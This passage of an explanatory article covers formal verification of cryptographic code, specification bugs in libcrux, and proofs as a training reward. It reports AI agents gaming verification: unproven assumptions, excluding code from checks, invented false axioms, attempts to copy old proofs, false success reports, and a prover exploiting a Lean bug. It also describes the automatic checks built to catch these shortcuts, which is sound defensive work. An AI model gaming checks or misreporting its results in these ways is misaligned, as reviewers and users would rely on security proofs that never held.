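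Two copies of the agent's own program would have communicated without error, because both would have made the same swap. The wrong keys were probably as hard to guess as the right ones, so an attacker would have found nothing to exploit. A program that other people had written from the same standard exposed the mistake. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications in a form that verifiers can read, so that a proof obligation would fail if a program made such a swap.

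The proofs also don't cover timing, which Philipp checks with dudect and a similar tool. Random numbers come from Linux through a small piece of code that GNATprove doesn't examine. GNATprove checks that callers follow this code's contract, but assumes that the code itself fulfills it. All the proofs would therefore still pass if the random numbers came from Debian's faulty generator.

### Passing the check without a proof

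While working on ML-KEM, the agent met obligations it couldn't prove. It got rid of them with a SPARK instruction called `Assume`. Here is a simplified example:

```ada
pragma Assume (Index in Buffer'Range);
Buffer (Index) := Value;
```

The second line is safe only if `Index` points inside the buffer. The first line makes GNATprove assume this without proof, even if it is false. The agent then reported success. A reviewer noticed the assumption, and Philipp added a rule against such assumptions to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using them but began to mark many pieces of code with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes that code from verification. Philipp decided against automatically banning this marking because some code, such as that for network connections, needs it, so reviewers have to judge each case.

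CryptoProver, a system built by Sun and colleagues, does the same policing automatically, a lesson they learned from an early version that failed badly. The early version worked on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library used in the messaging app Signal, for which human experts had already written proofs. The researchers removed the proofs and left 1,178 gaps for an agent to fill. After 52 hours of running time and $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the library's obligations. An audit then found 11 proofs that depended on axioms (statements accepted without proof) the agent had made up. Ten of them were false, including one that amounted to claiming that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs worked on their own but broke proofs elsewhere.

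The agent's instructions had forbidden new axioms, broken modules and changes to the specification. Software enforced only the rule against changing the specification. That rule held through all 451 rounds of work, but the agent broke the other two. The same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 statements in fresh sessions for $45, so the failures weren't due to a lack of ability.

CryptoProver now runs eight automatic checks after each round. Seven deal with the following shortcuts, and the eighth blocks edits to files the researchers have frozen.

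| Shortcut | Check |
|---|---|
| Leave a gap and claim it is closed | Count the gaps before and after |
| Invent an axiom | Allow only axiom names that existed at the start |
| Weaken the specification | Compare it with a copy the agent can't reach |
| Break another module | Verify every edited file again |
| Alter the verifier or its settings | Compare the files before and after |
| Copy the old proof from the project's history | Reject commands that read it |
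| Use a construct that skips the proof | Don't allow the number of such constructs to rise |

The last check avoids Philipp's difficulty with `SPARK_Mode => Off` because it allows existing exceptions and rejects only new ones. It helps that CryptoProver's agents change only the proofs, not the code. An agent writing a new program has no earlier count of exceptions to compare with.

With these checks, an agent using Claude Fable 5 completed the library's proofs and internal specifications in 11.4 hours for $466.99, and added no axioms to the 48 it started with. Without the checks and supporting tools, the same model spent 7.4 hours and $1,117 and then claimed to have finished, but seven errors remained. It also tried 38 times to look through the project's history. The library's developers had needed three people and five months for their own proofs, but Sun and colleagues warn against comparing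 this directly with 11.4 hours. Humans had given the agent the public contracts, a library of proved facts and the order in which to work on the modules.

Other groups also check agents' proofs independently. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system for proofs about the timing of real-time software, audits each finished proof in a separate process, so that nothing the agent did in its own session can affect the result. Ho and colleagues still saw models try to "cheat" with unsound assumptions or weakened goals, and they rely on people to read every important theorem.

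An agent can also leave a misleading result by proving only the easy parts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts and Beyond*, asked a general coding agent to prove memory safety for the 25 functions in a C library's SHA-256 and SHA-224 code. It stopped after 11. Their audit showed that none of the 11 contains a loop. Four only return an error code, five make a single call to outside code, and two pass their work to a function the agent had not proved. The command that builds the proofs reported success even though six of the ten files it listed did not exist. Two contracts also allowed the caller to pass a null pointer but required a complete data structure at that address. With the researchers' own method, Accord, the same model proved all 25 functions, and people spent about seven hours on review.

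### Wrong specifications in verified libraries

Human experts have made similar mistakes. Libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen (also called CE Labs), has formal proofs for part of its code. In February 2026, after another firm reported vulnerabilities in its libraries, Cryspen replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) then reported three bugs in that code.

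The first was in the specification of ML-KEM, the standard form of Kyber. To save space, ML-KEM stores some numbers in only d bits, and decompression turns a stored value x back into a number on the circle of 3329:

⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The specification added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1), apparently copied from the neighbouring formula for compression. With d = 1, which ML-KEM uses for message bits, the correct formula gives 0 for a zero and 1665 for a one, but the specification's formula gave 832 and 2496. Kyber decodes 832 as a zero and 833 as a one, so an error of +1 would have flipped either bit. Without any error, both values decode correctly, so a simple round-trip test of the formula would have passed.

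The second bug was in the specification of encryption, which left out a conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. Libcrux's code was right in both places. A finished proof connecting the code to the specification would have failed because the two disagreed, but the project's build settings skipped that proof. The third bug was a false lemma (an intermediate statement in a proof) that certain 12-bit numbers fit into one bit. The build settings skipped that check too because it was slow, while the documentation listed the module as fully verified.

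Symbolic Software is one side of a bitter dispute, and its post exaggerates a little. It claims that the wrong formula disagrees with the standard on every input for all five values of d, but for d = 11 the two formulas agree on about 69% of inputs, including zero. The main findings are easy to check by hand, though. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted sixteen vulnerabilities in six of Cryspen's projects, many of them in code around the proofs. One was a 32-bit message counter that wrapped around to zero and so repeated its nonces. The accompanying academic paper, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), compares libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library.

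In Cryspen's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argued that developers should state exactly what they have verified and against which specifications, and announced that the company was revising its documentation to do so. That is good advice, but a reader of the old documentation would have needed to inspect the build files to learn that some proofs never ran.

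Ho and colleagues guard against wrong specifications in three ways. They copy the published standard into Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, almost line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. They also run their specifications on the standard's published examples, a test that would have exposed both of libcrux's specification errors. Finally, they prove properties that the specifications should have, for example that decryption reverses encryption.

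They also list what their proofs assume. The Rust compiler, two tools that translate Rust into Lean, Lean's checker, and their hand-written descriptions of processor instructions must be correct, and other code must call the library correctly. Only the formal standards and instruction descriptions need careful reading, and they take up about 2,800 lines, compared with 16,700 lines of Rust and 125,000 lines of proofs, mostly written by agents.

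A precondition can also hide a flaw, so that the proof is valid but the library is vulnerable. For a function in the C library openHiTLS that stores random bytes for later use, Accord wrote a contract requiring the caller to choose an algorithm first. The function was safe without this condition, so a reviewer asked why it was there. If a program stored the bytes before choosing an algorithm, the library accepted an empty buffer. Choosing the algorithm then set the expected length to 16, and a later function read 16 bytes from the empty buffer. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

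### Proving that a secret stays secret

None of secunet's contracts required that a key stay secret, but such a requirement can be specified and proved. Arquint, Kishor and colleagues (2025), in *The Secrets Must Not Flow*, start with a small Go program that sends messages over a network. A shared secret key authenticates each message, and the program keeps the key in a data structure called `c`. One line of code is enough to leak it:

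```go
fmt.Printf("%v\n", c)
```

The line prints the whole structure, including the key. Programmers add such lines while debugging, and functional tests usually ignore extra output.

The method, called Diodon, begins with a formal model of the protocol, in which the attacker controls the entire network. An automatic tool proves properties of the model, such as that the attacker never learns a key. The model also lists what each participant may send. The researchers then separate a small core, which carries out the protocol, from the rest of the program. They annotate the core with contracts and prove that it sends only what the model allows.

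For everything outside the core, the output must not depend on the secrets. If O(x, s) is what this code outputs for public input x and secret s, the rule is

O(x, s) = O(x, s′)

for all x, s and s′. This is a hyperproperty of the same form as the timing rule in KyberSlash. An automatic analysis checks it by following secret data through the program, much as REAL's detector follows untrusted input. The researchers designed their analysis to cover every possible flow, however, so it may raise false alarms but shouldn't miss a leak, provided the program has no data races (threads that interfere with each other's memory) and avoids a few other faults. It reports the print statement above.

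Arquint and colleagues applied this to an Amazon program of more than 100,000 lines that manages cloud computers. They proved that the keys for its encrypted sessions stay secret, writing detailed proofs for only about 1% of the code in less than three person-months. The password that agents printed in syft's reports is the same kind of leak, but a proof could catch it only if someone first marked the password as a secret.

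### Proof as a training reward

A proof checker avoids many of the problems with the rewards in the earlier sections. Its result doesn't depend on the skill of an attacker, and a model can't change it with reassuring names or comments. The first large successes were in mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, published in 2025, learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs. It proved 88.9% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, and 49 of 658 from the harder PutnamBench. However, members of the Lean community noticed that a smaller version of the model had learned during training to exploit a bug in Lean that let incomplete proofs through.

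Alex Wilf and colleagues also tried this with programs in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025). They had a model propose formal specifications in Verus, the Rust verifier that CryptoProver also uses. A solver wrote programs and proofs to meet these specifications and learned from those that Verus accepted. After training, it solved up to 9.6 times more benchmark problems than the original model. These were short programming problems with no security requirements.

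The solver in that experiment could not change the specification. If a model writes both the contract and the program, and its reward is the checker's approval, the first row of the `unpack` table becomes the easiest way to win. A contract with no postconditions makes every program correct. Chuanhao Yan and colleagues dealt with this in *Re:Form* (2025), which trained small models to write programs in Dafny, another language with built-in verification. They compared the model's contract with a reference contract, and the verifier had to prove two things:

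- Every input that the reference precondition allows, the model's precondition allows too.
- Every result that the model's postcondition allows, the reference postcondition allows too.

The first rule catches the fourth row of the `unpack` table, where the contract excluded dangerous archives, and the second catches the first two rows. But someone has to write the reference contract. AlphaVerus, a system that translates verified Dafny programs into Verus, has a separate filter for programs that satisfy the checker without doing the task. Philipp notes that the same evasions had turned up in AlphaVerus as in his own agents' work.

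Proofs are also hard to produce, and a group of attempts that all fail gives the model nothing to learn from. On VERINA, a 2025 benchmark in Lean, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a successful proof for only 3.6%. At that rate, about three quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no successful proof. Later models are far better. Ho and colleagues asked several of them to complete seven difficult proofs about cryptographic code, and Claude Opus 5 completed all seven, at less than half the cost of Opus 4.8.

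Supporters of formal proof argue that, unlike the other methods, it lets a machine check a prohibition for every input. Critics reply that it only moves the difficulty into the specification, where it is harder to see. The experience with libcrux and FrodoKEM partly supports the critics, but a specification is usually much shorter than the program and its proof, and people can reuse it. For example, the published ML-KEM standard applies to every implementation of ML-KEM.

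Some prohibitions need almost no new specification. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 project in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used agents to prove a property of 239 test programs that developers had written for fuzzing 123 open-source libraries. The property was that each program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a failed check or an error that AddressSanitizer would report. The proofs cover all of these inputs, not just the ones a fuzzer tries.

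No standard, however, contains rules about who may read which file, like the one missing from the LocalAI task. If a contract omits such a rule, a program that leaks files can satisfy it as well as a secure program can. The critics are right about these rules, and someone has to find out what the owner wants before any proof begins.

Cost is the other obstacle to using proofs as a reward. Ho and colleagues estimate that proofs written from scratch cost a few dollars per line of Rust on average. The smallest tasks in LSCBench need a median of 94 lines, which at $3 a line comes to about $280 for one attempt and $2,300 for a group of eight attempts. Most code is easier to verify than cryptography, and the price is falling quickly, but running a test suite costs almost nothing by comparison.
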